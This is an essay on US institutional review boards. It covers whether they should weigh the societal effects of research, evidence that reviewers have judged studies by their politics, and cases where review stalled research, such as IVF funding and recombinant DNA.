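Morris and colleagues add a psychological reason to keep the boards' task narrow. They cite an experiment by Levari and colleagues (2018), who gave mock review boards sets of invented proposals and gradually reduced the share that were unethical. The reviewers kept flagging the same percentage, apparently by widening their idea of what counted as unethical. If real boards behave this way, allowing them to look for societal harm would lead them to find it in more and more studies. The last principle of the Mudd Code would confine boards to "major and significant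 risks to human subjects".

Many boards may already consider societal effects. Morris and colleagues cite interviews in which the researcher Robert Klitzman found that board members ignored the clause. *Dealing With the Long-Term Social Implications of Research* (2011) reports that boards often consider social implications even though the regulations strongly discourage it. The argument depends on the claim that subjects fare worse when boards do this. If many boards already do, it should be possible to check whether subjects fare worse under those that do it most, but the argument's defenders offer no such comparison. Even if the claim is true, it counts only against giving the extra work to IRBs. A separate body could review societal effects without taking any of the boards' time.

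## The case for reviewing societal effects

Supporters of societal-effects review, meaning any review of downstream harm to people who are not research subjects, disagree about who should carry it out. Robert Schwartz, the legal scholar who traced the clause to the dispute over race and IQ, wanted IRBs to do it. Several later proposals would add a separate review, usually tied to funding.

### Letting IRBs count distant harm

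Schwartz's main complaint in 1983 was that review boards count the societal benefits of knowledge but not its societal risks, an asymmetry SACHRP also criticized in 2022. This biases review toward approval, so a study can pass because the board left out the best reason to refuse it.

One of his cases was a trial of a sleeping pill. Such a trial may be quite safe for the volunteers, particularly if they spend the night in a clinic and cannot drive home in the morning. If regulators then approve the pill, patients will take it without that supervision, and some may crash their cars, hurting themselves or other drivers. A board can count future patients' better sleep toward the importance of the knowledge, but under the clause it cannot count the crashes, even though both would follow from the same approval.

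Schwartz's other case suggests that boards could not restore the balance by ignoring distant benefits too. Laetrile, a substance derived from apricot pits, was a popular cancer treatment in the 1970s, although there was no good evidence that it worked. A trial was valuable only for its effect on policy, since a clear result might settle whether the law should let patients have the drug. A board that ignored that effect would have had no benefit to weigh against the risks to the patients in the trial. Yet an effect on policy is the example the clause gives of what boards should leave out. Much ordinary research has the same problem, because healthy volunteers seldom benefit medically from taking part. Boards therefore need to count distant benefits, and Schwartz thought they should count distant harms as well.

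He also argued that if the board does not ask about these harms, nobody will. The sleeping pill is a poor example, because the FDA judges a drug's safety before a company can sell it and can require a warning about driving. The argument is stronger for a method of predicting which employees are likely to quit. Employers can start using the method without any agency's approval, so a board that reviewed the study might be the only outside body to ask what they would do with it.

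Some people on boards think they can already do what Schwartz wanted. One reader of an essay by Elisa Hurley for PRIM&R argued that boards have to judge the importance of the expected knowledge, and that sometimes it "will be negative". The reader thought a board should subtract from a study's value if people will foreseeably lose benefits or go to prison because of it. Hausman read the same words to mean that knowledge is no less important for being dangerous. His reading fits the text better, because a board that subtracted those harms from a study's value would still be counting long-range harm.

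### Schwartz's answer on politics

Schwartz responded to the fear of politicized boards by treating disagreement among them as a strength of local decision-making. One university's board might reject a study of folk doctors because its members dislike the policy the findings could support, while another university's board, with different members and a different community, might approve a similar study. No single board would then decide what scholars across the country may investigate.

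That is a fair answer to anyone who fears a national censor, but it does not help a researcher whose own board has rejected a study. A professor cannot easily change universities to get it approved, and a graduate student has even less choice. Hurley's reader, who wanted boards to weigh downstream harm, remembered a discussion at a PRIM&R meeting that showed some IRB staff would consider research supporting gun control harmful. The reader saw no clear basis for resolving such conflicts, but still thought boards could not ignore the questions.

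Disagreement among local boards also does little to protect the people who would be harmed. Once a sleeping pill is on the market, pharmacies will sell it even in towns whose boards would have refused the trial. Local judgment is worth more when the harm is also local, as when a study might embarrass one small town.

Review has also become less local since Schwartz wrote. The Common Rule now requires a single board to review some multi-site studies (Comeau, Silverman and colleagues, 2024, *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges*). That board decides for every site, so those studies lose the variety that Schwartz valued.

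Boards have been reluctant to make this kind of judgment. *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* (Evans, 2024) describes how HHS, when drafting its medical privacy rule, proposed that boards weigh a study's public benefit before letting researchers use people's records without consent. Many IRBs objected that they felt unqualified to balance public against private interests, or to judge consistently which lines of research matter to society, though Schwartz had counted inconsistency as an advantage. HHS weakened the requirement in 2000 and deleted it in 2002.

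Defenders of Schwartz can cite practice in other countries. Waeiss and colleagues, who oppose widening what IRBs review, concede that only the United States prohibits research ethics committees from considering downstream consequences. They also say these committees are ill-equipped to anticipate such consequences. Foreign practice shows that a country can give its committees this job, but it is not evidence that they do it well.

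### Bystanders and groups

A narrower reform would require boards to protect outsiders from the study itself, and perhaps from the immediate effects of publishing it, but not to judge everything the knowledge might lead to. The Tuskegee study supports this reform. According to SACHRP, from 1975 the government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis as a result of the untreated men's infections.

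The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman documented other ways in which medical research can hurt bystanders. A volunteer in a vaccine study might infect people at home, and a drug that damages a volunteer's genes might cause birth defects in children born later. David Resnik and Richard Sharp argued in 2006 that IRBs should deal with such risks because of the general duty to avoid harm. They would have limited the boards' task to people the research affects directly.

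Hausman wrote his article partly to answer Resnik and Sharp. His main objection was to giving IRBs the job of protecting outsiders, which he thought they had neither the mandate nor the time to do. The article first raises some awkward questions. One is whether a board should count the crimes that a seriously ill prisoner might commit after release if treated in a study. Another is whether it should prefer poor volunteers to rich ones because a poor volunteer's dependents would lose less income if something went wrong. Hausman admitted that these questions do not refute Resnik and Sharp, since any body that protected outsiders would face them. General rules, such as ignoring any harm that comes from saving a subject's life, could deal with most of them.

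In some studies, researchers deliberately infect volunteers with a disease that could spread to people outside the study. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* notes that US rules set no specific limit on the risk to these bystanders and do not require their consent. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch has pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that bystanders and participants matter equally.

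Kimmelman, Lynch and Seema Shah, a specialist in medical ethics, faced the problem when they served on an expert panel about Zika, a virus that can cause severe birth defects. The panel had to decide whether researchers could ethically infect volunteers to test vaccines. The Hastings Center reports that the panel found such a trial might be justifiable in principle, with adequate protection for volunteers and bystanders, but was not justifiable at the time. Plans for field trials of vaccines were already under way, and it was unclear whether infecting volunteers would speed up a vaccine enough to justify the risk.

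The panel thus did much of what Schwartz wanted boards to do, because it weighed the results' value to society against a risk to outsiders. But that risk was harm from conducting the research, which is easier to estimate than what people may do with a finding years later. In Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues' *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018), members of the panel wrote that existing oversight handles both bystander risk and social value poorly. According to the University of Washington's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, they wanted risky trials whose social value is highly contingent to go to a small group of reviewers, drawn from a national database for each case, instead of being left to local boards. The group would publish its opinion.

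Other countries give ordinary committees more of this work. Under Australia's national statement on research ethics, which SACHRP quotes, committees that review animal-to-human transplants must consider the risk to close contacts and the possibility of a catastrophic new infection. In Australia, the board in Hausman's monkey-liver case would itself have had to weigh the danger to the public, instead of checking that somebody else knew about it.

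Harm to groups is harder for IRBs to consider because it usually comes from the findings. Experts interviewed for *Thought leader perspectives on benefits and harms in precision medicine research* mentioned studies of intelligence, criminality and substance abuse, in which any difference between groups could reinforce a stereotype. SACHRP's examples include a study of alcohol use in an identifiable community, where researchers might do harm by publishing without consulting the community first. SACHRP would let a board ask for that consultation. Hausman would not, because he read the clause as excluding every risk that comes from findings, even risks to the participants. OHRP's 2021 workshop on third parties also left out people whose risks arise from the knowledge gained. A board is therefore fairly unlikely to be challenged for considering infection in a volunteer's household, but if it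 considers stigma, it is relying on advice that other readers of the rule dispute.

Informed consent cannot make up for leaving societal effects out of ethics review. Waeiss and colleagues point out that someone who refuses to join a study because it may stigmatize their group is still exposed to the stigma if other members take part. Researchers can also create groups through their analysis. If a program sorts people into a category nobody had noticed before, there is no community to consult, and the people in it may not know they belong to it.

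### Reasons for a separate review

Even a board that is willing to consider harm to bystanders does not review research without human subjects. Largely for this reason, Bernstein and colleagues started the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which Stanford researchers must complete before they receive certain grants. The requirement depends on who funds the work, so it applies to a new algorithm as well as to an experiment on volunteers.

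The founders also wanted to influence projects early. Checklists and voluntary consultations reach only the researchers who choose to use them. AI conferences can require everyone to discuss societal effects, but only once the paper is finished. By then the researchers have chosen their data, their model and how to test it. Asking who is missing from the data is more useful before they collect it.

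A separate body can also have different members from an IRB. Stanford's panel drew on faculty from fields as different as anthropology, engineering and medicine, and each proposal went to one person close to its field and another with a complementary view. Because no federal regulation governed the panel, its founders could change the process as they learned. They thought the detailed rules IRBs must follow can encourage "ethical window dressing".

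The founders meant the panel to coach researchers. It could recommend against funding a project, but only as a last resort, and the funding program kept the final decision. This answers part of the AAUP's objection, because a researcher can argue with a panelist who fears a study's political effects, and the panelist's opinion alone does not stop the work. But advice is closer to a veto when the adviser can delay funding, since a researcher with salaries to pay may accept a change that seems pointless. The founders admitted that panelists were inclined to act as reviewers rather than coaches.

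Hurley gave a more general reason in her essay for PRIM&R. Researchers use public money and goodwill, and in return the public expects their work to serve the public good. She thought academic freedom was compatible with asking researchers to take some responsibility for how others use their results. AI seemed especially pressing to her because a system trained on records of an unequal society will tend to repeat that society's inequalities, and because people often can't tell how the system reached a decision.

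Hurley also wondered whether all research should face such questions. She mentioned the gunman who killed ten Black people in a Buffalo grocery store in May 2022 and who cited genetics research to justify his racism. No panel could have predicted that crime from a grant proposal, but a panel could have taken the modest, realistic step of asking the geneticists how they would present their results to make them harder for racists to misuse. Hurley did not choose between deleting the clause and setting up separate bodies.

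The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) combined the two approaches. The British institute held workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions and interviewed eight experts. It found that research ethics committees often lack the training and time to review AI research, and that a single review before the work begins will miss problems that appear later. It also noted how quickly findings can become products, with companies selling text-to-image services less than a year after the first research on the technique in 2020 and 2021. Harm from such a product could occur too soon to count as a long-range effect.

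The institute's main recommendations were:

- committees should ask researchers for a statement of broader societal impacts, and review high-risk projects more than once, for example when researchers collect data and again when they publish;
- committees should include people from several disciplines and people whom the research may affect;
- corporate laboratories should disclose more about how their committees reach decisions;
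- funders and conferences should reward or require attention to societal effects, and funders and institutions should pay for the reviewing.

An American IRB could adopt only some of these recommendations. It could ask for an impact statement, but under the clause it should not count the long-range harms described there as risks of the research. The clause does not limit the recommendations for funders.

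Work on portable brain scanners supports a similar case for review. Enthusiasts can build some low-field MRI machines for as little as $21,000, according to Comeau and colleagues, so scanning may spread to schools, shops and amateur laboratories. Evans feared that schools might classify some children as "small-brained" and give up on them. She pointed out that the novelist Anatole France's brain weighed about half as much as Ivan Turgenev's. People could also use findings from scanned children to draw conclusions about children whose parents had refused the scans.

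Comeau and colleagues suggested using boards like Stanford's for this research. Adding such a review to the Common Rule would require a change in regulation, but institutions could start at once with studies the rule does not cover. Comeau and colleagues wanted IRBs to assess the scanners' societal impact as well.

### Objections to a separate review

A panel of professors has no more public mandate than an IRB. Hausman's demand that people at risk should have some say applies to both, and Evans complained that ethicists keep proposing expert committees and small focus groups. She favored a "social licence", meaning broad public approval for a kind of research, and suggested online tools that let many people deliberate and that identify where they agree. Such a process might set general policy on brain scans in schools, but it would be far too slow for individual grant proposals, so somebody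 would still have to apply the policy to each one. A panel that only gives advice also needs less of a mandate than a board that can forbid research.

Evans also gave a constitutional reason for keeping the government out of these decisions. She thought that officials who suppressed research as misguided or of low value would raise serious First Amendment problems. A private university or foundation that attaches conditions to its own money would not raise them in the same way. But a voluntary scheme cannot bind people who decline to join. Evans replied that a mandatory rule also does little if nobody pays to enforce it, and she expected that nobody would pay to enforce one against thousands of amateurs building scanners at home. Her reply is less persuasive when there are only a few large organizations to watch.

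Workload may be the most practical difficulty. Waeiss and colleagues, who include members of the ESR team, admit that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals would take a great deal of faculty time and could delay grants. They also fear that a large scheme would turn into a checklist. They suggest rewarding ethical conduct in tenure decisions and giving researchers extra money for costly precautions, but neither would reduce the number of proposals. Reading most proposals briefly and discussing only the worrying ones would help more, though it depends on the first reader noticing which ones those are.

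Separate bodies can also interfere with each other. Waeiss and colleagues warn that new regulators tend to communicate badly and apply rules unevenly, and a researcher might have to satisfy an IRB and a societal panel with different requirements. As SACHRP notes, universities already run separate committees for radiation and for hazardous biological materials, and IRBs can rely on those committees' judgment.

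A review tied to grants covers only researchers who need those grants. The European Research Council can make a researcher's promised precautions part of the grant contract, but a company that pays for its own research has no outside funder to impose such terms. Bernstein and colleagues suggested that companies could attach a similar review to something else their researchers need, such as permission to hire staff or take on interns. Each company would still decide whether to impose this condition on itself.

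## Have reviewers judged research by its politics?

Some review boards have rejected research because of the possible political effects of its findings, although under federal rules since 1981, they were supposed to disregard such effects. The best evidence is an experiment from the 1980s. Most of the later evidence comes from researchers who lost disputes with boards, so it cannot show how often this happens.

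### The 1985 experiment

Ceci, Peters and Plotkin (1985), in *Human subjects review, personal values, and the regulation of social science research*, described how about 150 university boards handled invented proposals for studies of hiring discrimination. Some of the studies would test for discrimination against ethnic minorities, others for discrimination against white men, which people then called reverse discrimination, and others for something less contentious, such as bias against obese applicants. Some proposals also had an ordinary ethical flaw, such as deceiving the subjects without properly explaining the deception afterwards, so the psychologists could compare the effect of a sensitive topic with the effect of an ethical problem.

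Boards rejected the politically sensitive proposals about twice as often as the others, and the reason they gave most often was the findings' possible political impact. *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (Duarte et al., 2015) reports that boards also approved the proposals on reverse discrimination less often than otherwise identical ones on discrimination against minorities.

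If a real study had found that large companies were turning away better-qualified white men, opponents of affirmative action would have cited it in court and in Congress. A board that rejected the proposal for that reason would be counting an effect on public policy, which the long-range effects clause forbids. The clause was already in force, and it did not stop these boards. It may still have restrained some of them, but nobody ran the experiment before 1981, so we can't tell whether boards would have behaved worse without it.

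The difference between the two kinds of discrimination study suggests that board members' values influenced their decisions. The wider gap between sensitive and neutral topics could also come from caution, since a study of race and hiring can embarrass a university whatever the result.

The 1985 experiment is limited evidence on its own. It is about forty years old, covered only one topic, and divided 150 boards among several versions of a proposal, which left few boards for each version. In *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*, written for the free-speech group FIRE, Honeycutt and Weiss argue for curbing the boards, which they say have begun policing ideas, but even they call the 1985 evidence "tentative".

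Ceci's experiment also weakens Robert Schwartz's case for letting boards in different communities disagree. *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards*, by Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, reports that in the experiment one university often approved a proposal without changes while another in the same city amended or refused it. Two boards in one city serve much the same community, so their disagreement more likely came from who sat on them, or from chance.

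Rosnow, Ceci and colleagues also cited a 1991 survey in which psychologists judged hypothetical studies. Those who stressed the ethical drawbacks were mostly women with recent doctorates in fields such as counseling, working in jobs that provided services, while those who stressed the benefits were mostly men with older doctorates in basic psychology, working in research. Changing who serves on a university's review board could therefore change its decisions, even if no one intended to favor a political side.

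Nobody seems to have repeated Ceci's experiment on real boards. The nearest attempt is *Balancing Risk and Rewards* (Sarsons and colleagues, 2022), a survey experiment on how boards decide, planned for April to June 2022. The trial registry lists it as "in development" and gives no results.

### Reviewers' own values

Researchers have found similar bias in reviewers who aren't asked to judge ethics. Duarte and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which research psychologists judged whether a manuscript was worth publishing. Some read that left-wing student activists were mentally healthier than other students, and others read that they were less healthy, but the methods and analysis were the same. The more liberal reviewers rated the manuscript more publishable, and its statistics better, when they read that the activists were healthier. The less liberal reviewers showed no such bias,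 but the experimenters identified no conservatives among them, so the result doesn't show whether conservatives would have favored the opposite finding.

In a 2012 survey of social psychologists, 82 percent of the liberals admitted at least slight bias against conservatives when reviewing a grant. That figure includes everyone who chose any answer above "not at all", some of whom may only have doubted their own objectivity. The 27 percent who chose the middle of the scale or higher are better evidence of bias.

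People who dislike a study's conclusion may also think the work behind it is poor. *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science* reports an experiment in which about a hundred people rated studies with morally offensive or neutral conclusions. On how well the research was conducted, the offensive studies averaged 3.36 and the neutral ones 3.76. The gap was smaller on whether the research deserved funding, with averages of 3.28 and 3.53. A reviewer who reacts this way may honestly believe they are objecting to the methods.

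Some boards reject studies for weak methods. In *Toward a Natural History of Ethical Censorship*, the sociologist Katz (2007) recounts a conversation between the legal scholar Malcolm Feeley and the chair of a well-known university's board. The chair held that any risk is too great in a badly designed study, even the risk of wasting a subject's time. The long-range effects clause does not restrict this kind of objection, so a board member who dislikes what a study may lead to can vote against it by citing its sample size.

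A board that keeps to its narrow task can also object to research on behalf of the subjects. In an interview with Washington Monthly, the historian Zachary Schrag said that boards hinder research on sexuality most, particularly research on sexual minorities, and called them "extremely squeamish" about such proposals. He thought that a board that protects gay teenagers by keeping researchers away may hurt them in the long run, because they lose findings that could show them they are not alone. He named no specific cases.

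Katz gives one example. The review board at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Mormon church, blocked an anonymous questionnaire asking gay Mormons what they thought of their church. Another researcher took the same design to Idaho State University, where the board saw no problem with it. Since the questionnaire was the same, any danger to the people answering it was probably much the same too.

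Hehman and Salmon, the two former board chairs at the University of Redlands, describe a more recent case in *How Institutional Review Boards can be (and are) Weaponized Against Academic Freedom*. With their own board's approval, they had studied how people react to certain sexually explicit images. In 2019 a professor at an East Coast college proposed to extend the study by tracking where people looked. His board refused, saying the images would harm students. He asked the chair, a biologist who had never done research on people, to display the images at a meeting, but the chair declined because he found them disturbing. When asked how they knew the images would do harm, the members said they did not know but felt that they would.

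Evidence does not always settle such disputes. In the Association for Psychological Science's *‘Sensitive’-Topics Research*, psychologists describe showing their review board evidence from studies that surveys about sex and trauma did participants little harm. The board answered that students in New Mexico might be unusually vulnerable. That was possible, but a board could say the same about any group nobody had yet studied.

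Some of these refusals may have been right. A board can reasonably worry about distressing students, and the accounts give the researchers' side. But the cases do show that a board can act on its members' values in many ways without mentioning public policy. A narrow remit stops boards from giving political effects as a reason, and probably stops some members from thinking about them, but a member's politics can still influence how risky they think a questionnaire is.

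### The breast-milk study in Alaska

A board in Alaska did say openly that it was worried about how findings would affect people outside the study. Yupik communities on St. Lawrence Island, in the Bering Sea, live near abandoned military dump sites and eat seal and walrus that may contain industrial chemicals. They wanted to know how much of these chemicals reached their babies. In 2005, the advocacy group Alaska Community Action on Toxics and scientists at the State University of New York at Albany designed a study for them in which about forty mothers would give 10 milliliters of breast milk one month and three months after birth.

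In *Environmental health and justice and the right to research*, Saxton, Brown and colleagues (2015) describe what followed. Their account is one-sided because several of them were applicants or worked for the group, but they quote the board's letters.

The group first applied in March 2007 to the Alaska Area Institutional Review Board, which reviews research with Alaska Natives for the federal Indian Health Service. In October the board replied that the study had "limited scientific value". It also feared that telling women what was in their milk would discourage them and others from breastfeeding and eating local foods. The group applied again in 2008, stressing how the study would encourage breastfeeding, but never received an answer. A board administrator later apologized and suggested the application had been lost in a move to electronic filing.

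In May 2010 the university in Albany approved the study through its own board, and the researchers began recruiting. The regional health provider made them stop in January 2011 because the Alaska board had not approved it. The board refused again that September. In 2012 it asked for an advisory board in each community, which would have to discuss the possible consequences for "*ALL*" breastfeeding mothers. It offered to approve the study if the researchers tested blood instead of milk. The researchers preferred milk because it contains more fat, which makes the tests more sensitive, and because it is what the babies drink. By November 2015 the board had still not approved the study, and the study's main federal grant had expired.

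The board had good reasons to care about breastfeeding. Part of its concern was clearly within its remit, since a participant who stopped nursing after seeing her own results would be a subject harmed by the study. A board could have argued either way about the risk to other mothers. That risk came from the findings, so on Hausman's reading of the clause the board could not consider it. But mothers might have reacted within weeks of hearing the news, and an effect that quick is not long-range.

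The letters show no sign of party politics or hostility to the communities. The board still had to choose between two public goods, breastfeeding and knowledge of contamination. Leaders in Savoonga, one of the island's villages, had told the board they hoped to use the results to change environmental laws. The board gave their judgment less weight than the possible loss of breastfeeding. This case supports the AAUP's argument better than most of the partisan stories do, because it shows that well-meaning reviewers who consider the effects of findings have to decide whose idea of the public good should prevail.

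A stricter exclusion might have prevented the dispute over other mothers, but the board could still have rejected the study on the grounds of its scientific value or the risk to the forty participants.

### Institutions that fear controversy

Board members may not object to a study themselves but worry that it will hurt their university's reputation. Hehman and Salmon quote a board chair who thought boards could protect an institution's reputation by "weeding out politically sensitive studies before they are approved". The chair thought respect for academic freedom was desirable at a private university but not indispensable.

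The psychologist Ron Roberts, who studied sex work among British students, met this kind of caution. After newspapers picked up a pilot study, his university's publicity office wrote to him about the attention because the students in the study were its own. An ethics committee later approved interviews with student lap dancers only if none of them attended that university. Students from other universities would have needed just as much protection from any harm the interviews could cause, so the condition makes more sense as protection for the university. Roberts's committees did not work under the American clause, so his case is evidence about committees' motives but not about the clause's effect.

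Katz collected several American examples:

- At the University of California, Los Angeles, a labor institute wrote a report criticizing the health benefits that Indian casinos gave their workers. The board banned its publication after an advocate for the tribes complained that nobody had submitted it for review.
- At the University of California, San Francisco, researchers wanted to find out how many shops in a poor neighborhood illegally sold single cigarettes. They had written promises from prosecutors not to charge anyone. The board consulted the university's lawyers and risk managers, then blocked the study because it would give shop clerks an occasion to break the law.
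- Another San Francisco study would have checked whether gay bathhouses followed public health rules. The board told the researcher to explain this to the managers and get their consent, which would have let the managers tidy up first.
- At a California State University campus, a board blocked a study of admissions that might have uncovered illegal affirmative action.

These studies threatened casino owners, shopkeepers, bathhouse managers and a university's own admissions staff. The studies also differed in their political appeal. A conservative would probably have welcomed the admissions study, and a union organizer the casino report. Katz thinks boards often protect third parties whom the findings could embarrass, although that isn't their job under the rules. In some of the cases, though, the board's formal reason was about ethics. Researchers who buy cigarettes illegally are inducing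 the clerk to commit an offense, and a board may object to that whatever it thinks of the tobacco trade.

A researcher's opponents can use an institution's caution to their advantage. Michael Bailey, a psychologist at Northwestern University, published a popular book in 2003 about men who become women. Transgender academics elsewhere objected to his theory of their motives, and he faced a complaint that he had done research on people without approval. The university investigated for more than two years before deciding he had not broken the federal rules. Honeycutt and Weiss report that professors have filed ethics complaints against FIRE's own surveys during data collection, before there were any findings to dispute.

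The long-range effects clause does little about this, because a university may still refuse a study that its board has approved. A strict reading of the clause would at least make the university refuse openly, in its own name, instead of letting the board refuse on ethical grounds. More openness from the boards would probably help too. When Katz wrote, the University of California, Los Angeles would not publish the names of its board's members. He wanted boards to record their decisions and give reasons that others could examine.

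Such stories can't show how common political refusals are, however many are collected. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many comparable proposals boards approved and how many they refused, and no national database records either number. Researchers who win approval quickly have nothing to publish about it, so the stories overrepresent conflict. They also leave out studies that nobody proposed. Katz believes that many researchers drop plans for original fieldwork and use existing data instead, and that nobody will ever measure precisely how much work the boards suppress. With thousands of boards in the country, even a hundred documented refusals would be consistent with either a rare problem or a widespread one that is mostly hidden.

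### Officials who choose or overrule the reviewers

Politicians can influence research more directly, by picking the reviewers or by ignoring them. The sociologist Devah Pager became known for experiments showing that employers discriminate by race and against people with criminal records. A temporary political appointee canceled a grant that the National Institute of Justice, a federal agency, had approved for her, on the stated ground that the government should not pay for deception in research. Katz linked the cancellation to the Republican administration's opposition to this way of investigating employers. The agency reversed the decision after the appointee left, but a university ethics board elsewhere on the East Coast blocked a similar study.

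In 2020 the first Trump administration used an ethics board to review grants for research with fetal tissue from abortions. The proposals had already passed scientific review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The health secretary appointed the board's 15 members. Its chair, Paige Comstock Cunningham, had once led the anti-abortion group Americans United for Life. The board met on July 31 and advised the secretary not to fund 13 of the 14 proposals. In April 2021 the Biden administration dropped the requirement for such a board.

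The members mainly disagreed about whether scientists should use tissue from abortions at all, which they could judge without forecasting what anyone would do with the findings. Most people who follow that question have made up their minds, so the choice of members largely determined the result. A supporter of the board could reply that this is how democracy should work. An elected government is closer to the representative institutions Hausman wanted than a panel of professors is. The difficulty for researchers is that the result changed with the next election, while the proposals and the science stayed much the same.

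The second Trump administration went further. In early 2025 the NIH began canceling grants it had already awarded, on subjects including diversity, gender identity and vaccine hesitancy. It told researchers by letter that their work no longer fit the agency's priorities. In June a federal judge in Boston, William Young, ruled that the terminations before him were illegal because the agency had not given a reasoned explanation for them. On August 21 the Supreme Court let the NIH withhold the money, about $783 million, while the case continued. Five of the nine justices thought that claims for payment probably belonged in the court that hears contract disputes with the government. A different majority of five left in place Young's ruling against the internal guidance behind the cancellations.

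Two weeks before the Supreme Court acted, President Trump signed an executive order on federal grants. It requires agencies to have senior appointees check that new calls for proposals and discretionary awards are consistent with the agency's priorities and the national interest. Agencies may still use scientific peer review, but the appointees must treat it as advice and may not routinely defer to it. The order also bars grants from funding racial preferences and the promotion of "anti-American values", among other things.

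An appointee who refuses a grant because the work might promote such values is judging its effect on society, in terms that another administration would define differently. This is close to what the AAUP feared, except that these reviewers are supposed to follow the government's politics. The order also covers far more than research on people, including grants for a new algorithm or a telescope, which an IRB would never see.

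A narrow remit for ethics boards cannot prevent these political judgments of research. The long-range effects clause binds the board that reviews a study, not the official who decides whether to fund it, and a government that wants political review can give a new body a wider remit. In 2025, federal agencies' legal duty to explain their decisions gave researchers more protection, though it was incomplete. Young could examine the agencies' reasons, and the guidance was struck down, although the funding was not restored at once. A professor whose university board refuses a study in a closed meeting usually has no comparable way to challenge the decision.

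## Has review stalled research?

Review has held up some kinds of research for years, but rarely because reviewers rejected a proposal. The longest stoppages began when officials required a review but left nobody to carry it out, or suspended work until they agreed on new rules. Ordinary IRB review delays and changes many studies but stops few.

### Delay and disagreement among IRBs

The AAUP cited a study prepared for NIH in which IRBs rejected few proposals outright but approved fewer than 20 percent as submitted. The changes to the rest could have ranged from rewording a consent form to dropping part of the study. The figure is more than twenty-five years old and does not measure how long the changes took. In the informal surveys that the AAUP drew on, some professors complained of excessive delays, while others said their boards had improved their proposals.

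Approval times are hard to compare. Rosenfeld (2020) explained in *Institutional Review Board Assessment* that boards have no agreed point at which to start counting. One board may start when an application arrives, and another when its staff decide the application is complete. The second board will seem faster even if researchers wait just as long. Hospitals adjust their performance figures for how ill their patients are, but boards have no comparable adjustment for difficult studies. Ethics review is also usually one of several reviews at an institution, and it may have to wait for the others. A researcher who blames the IRB for a four-month delay may have spent half that time waiting for another office.

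An average can also hide the few studies that were stalled, since a board that approves most proposals within a month could still hold up a handful for years. Rosenfeld wanted boards to look at the full range of their review times, particularly the outliers. One outlier was the breast-milk study in Alaska, which the regional board had still not approved after more than eight years.

Rosenfeld accepted that boards sometimes disagree for good reason. Two boards may rightly reach different decisions about a risky drug trial if only one of their hospitals has an intensive care unit. He objected to differences that nobody can explain, like those Ceci's team found between universities in the same city.

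Unexplained differences between boards cause the most trouble when a study has many sites. If twenty hospitals run one trial and each has its own board, the researchers may receive twenty sets of changes to the consent form, some of them incompatible, and they cannot open the last site until the slowest board has finished. Most multi-site trials must now use a single board, which removes that problem, but the hospitals' other reviews remain, so the change may save less time than it seems to. A refusal by the single board also stops the trial at all twenty sites, whereas researchers refused by one hospital's board could previously go ahead at the other nineteen.

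Review can be quick if someone pays for speed. Commercial IRBs, which review studies for a fee, competed for drug companies' business partly by being fast, and Rosenfeld credited them with raising expectations of university boards. But until fairly recently, commercial IRBs mostly handled routine studies with well-understood risks, so their speed is weak evidence of how fast a board could judge a new kind of danger.

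### The board that ceased to exist

A much longer stoppage affected research on in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body. In 1975 HEW adopted a rule that it could not fund research on human IVF until an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the proposal and advised whether it was ethically acceptable. The department's secretary could reject that advice, so the rule did not require the board's approval, although people often describe it that way.

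Pierre Soupart, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, wanted to know whether fertilizing eggs in a laboratory caused chromosome defects. NIH's scientific reviewers supported his application in 1977, and it went to the new board. The first baby conceived by IVF was born in England in July 1978, while the board was considering the subject. In May 1979, after hearings around the country, the board reported that IVF research could be ethically acceptable under certain conditions, including that researchers not keep embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

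The department never acted on the report. It let the board lapse in 1980 and did not replace it, but left the 1975 rule in force. Soupart died in 1981 without receiving his grant. HEW's successor, HHS, announced in 1988 that it would set up a new board but never did. Congress removed the requirement in June 1993.

For about thirteen years, the federal government could not fund this research because there was nobody to give the required advice. The only board that had considered the question had found such research acceptable in principle. An official who opposed the research could block its funding by leaving the board's seats empty, without refusing any application or giving reasons that a researcher could challenge. The fetal tissue board of 2020 at least had to meet and vote on each proposal.

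The missing board may not have been the only obstacle. Many Americans objected to research on embryos, and they kept objecting after 1993. In December 1994, President Clinton ruled out federal money for creating embryos for research, and since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. Perhaps opponents would have won a similar ban in the 1980s if the Ethics Advisory Board had survived. But they would have had to win it in public, and with an explicit ban, researchers would have known exactly what the government would not pay for.

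The rule also did not stop IVF. The first American baby conceived by the technique was born in Virginia in December 1981, and private clinics then developed it with their patients' fees. But the country lost publicly funded research, including work like Soupart's on whether the procedure was safe. The clinics' own experiments needed no advice from a federal board, so the condition on federal money moved part of a contested field outside federal oversight.

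### Recombinant DNA and rules that could change

Biologists faced a different system when they learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss how to resume them safely.

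NIH issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. They banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and sorted the rest by estimated risk. Low-risk work could be done on an ordinary laboratory bench, while riskier work needed sealed facilities or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Most researchers could therefore do some work while experts debated the risks.

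The guidelines were strict because nobody had good evidence about the danger, and NIH relaxed them as evidence came in. In one test, scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus. NIH eased the rules in 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments were exempt or needed only light local oversight.

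Local politics caused some delay too. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a panel of residents, who heard from scientists on both sides and recommended letting the work proceed with extra precautions. The halt ended after about seven months, when the council adopted most of the panel's advice.

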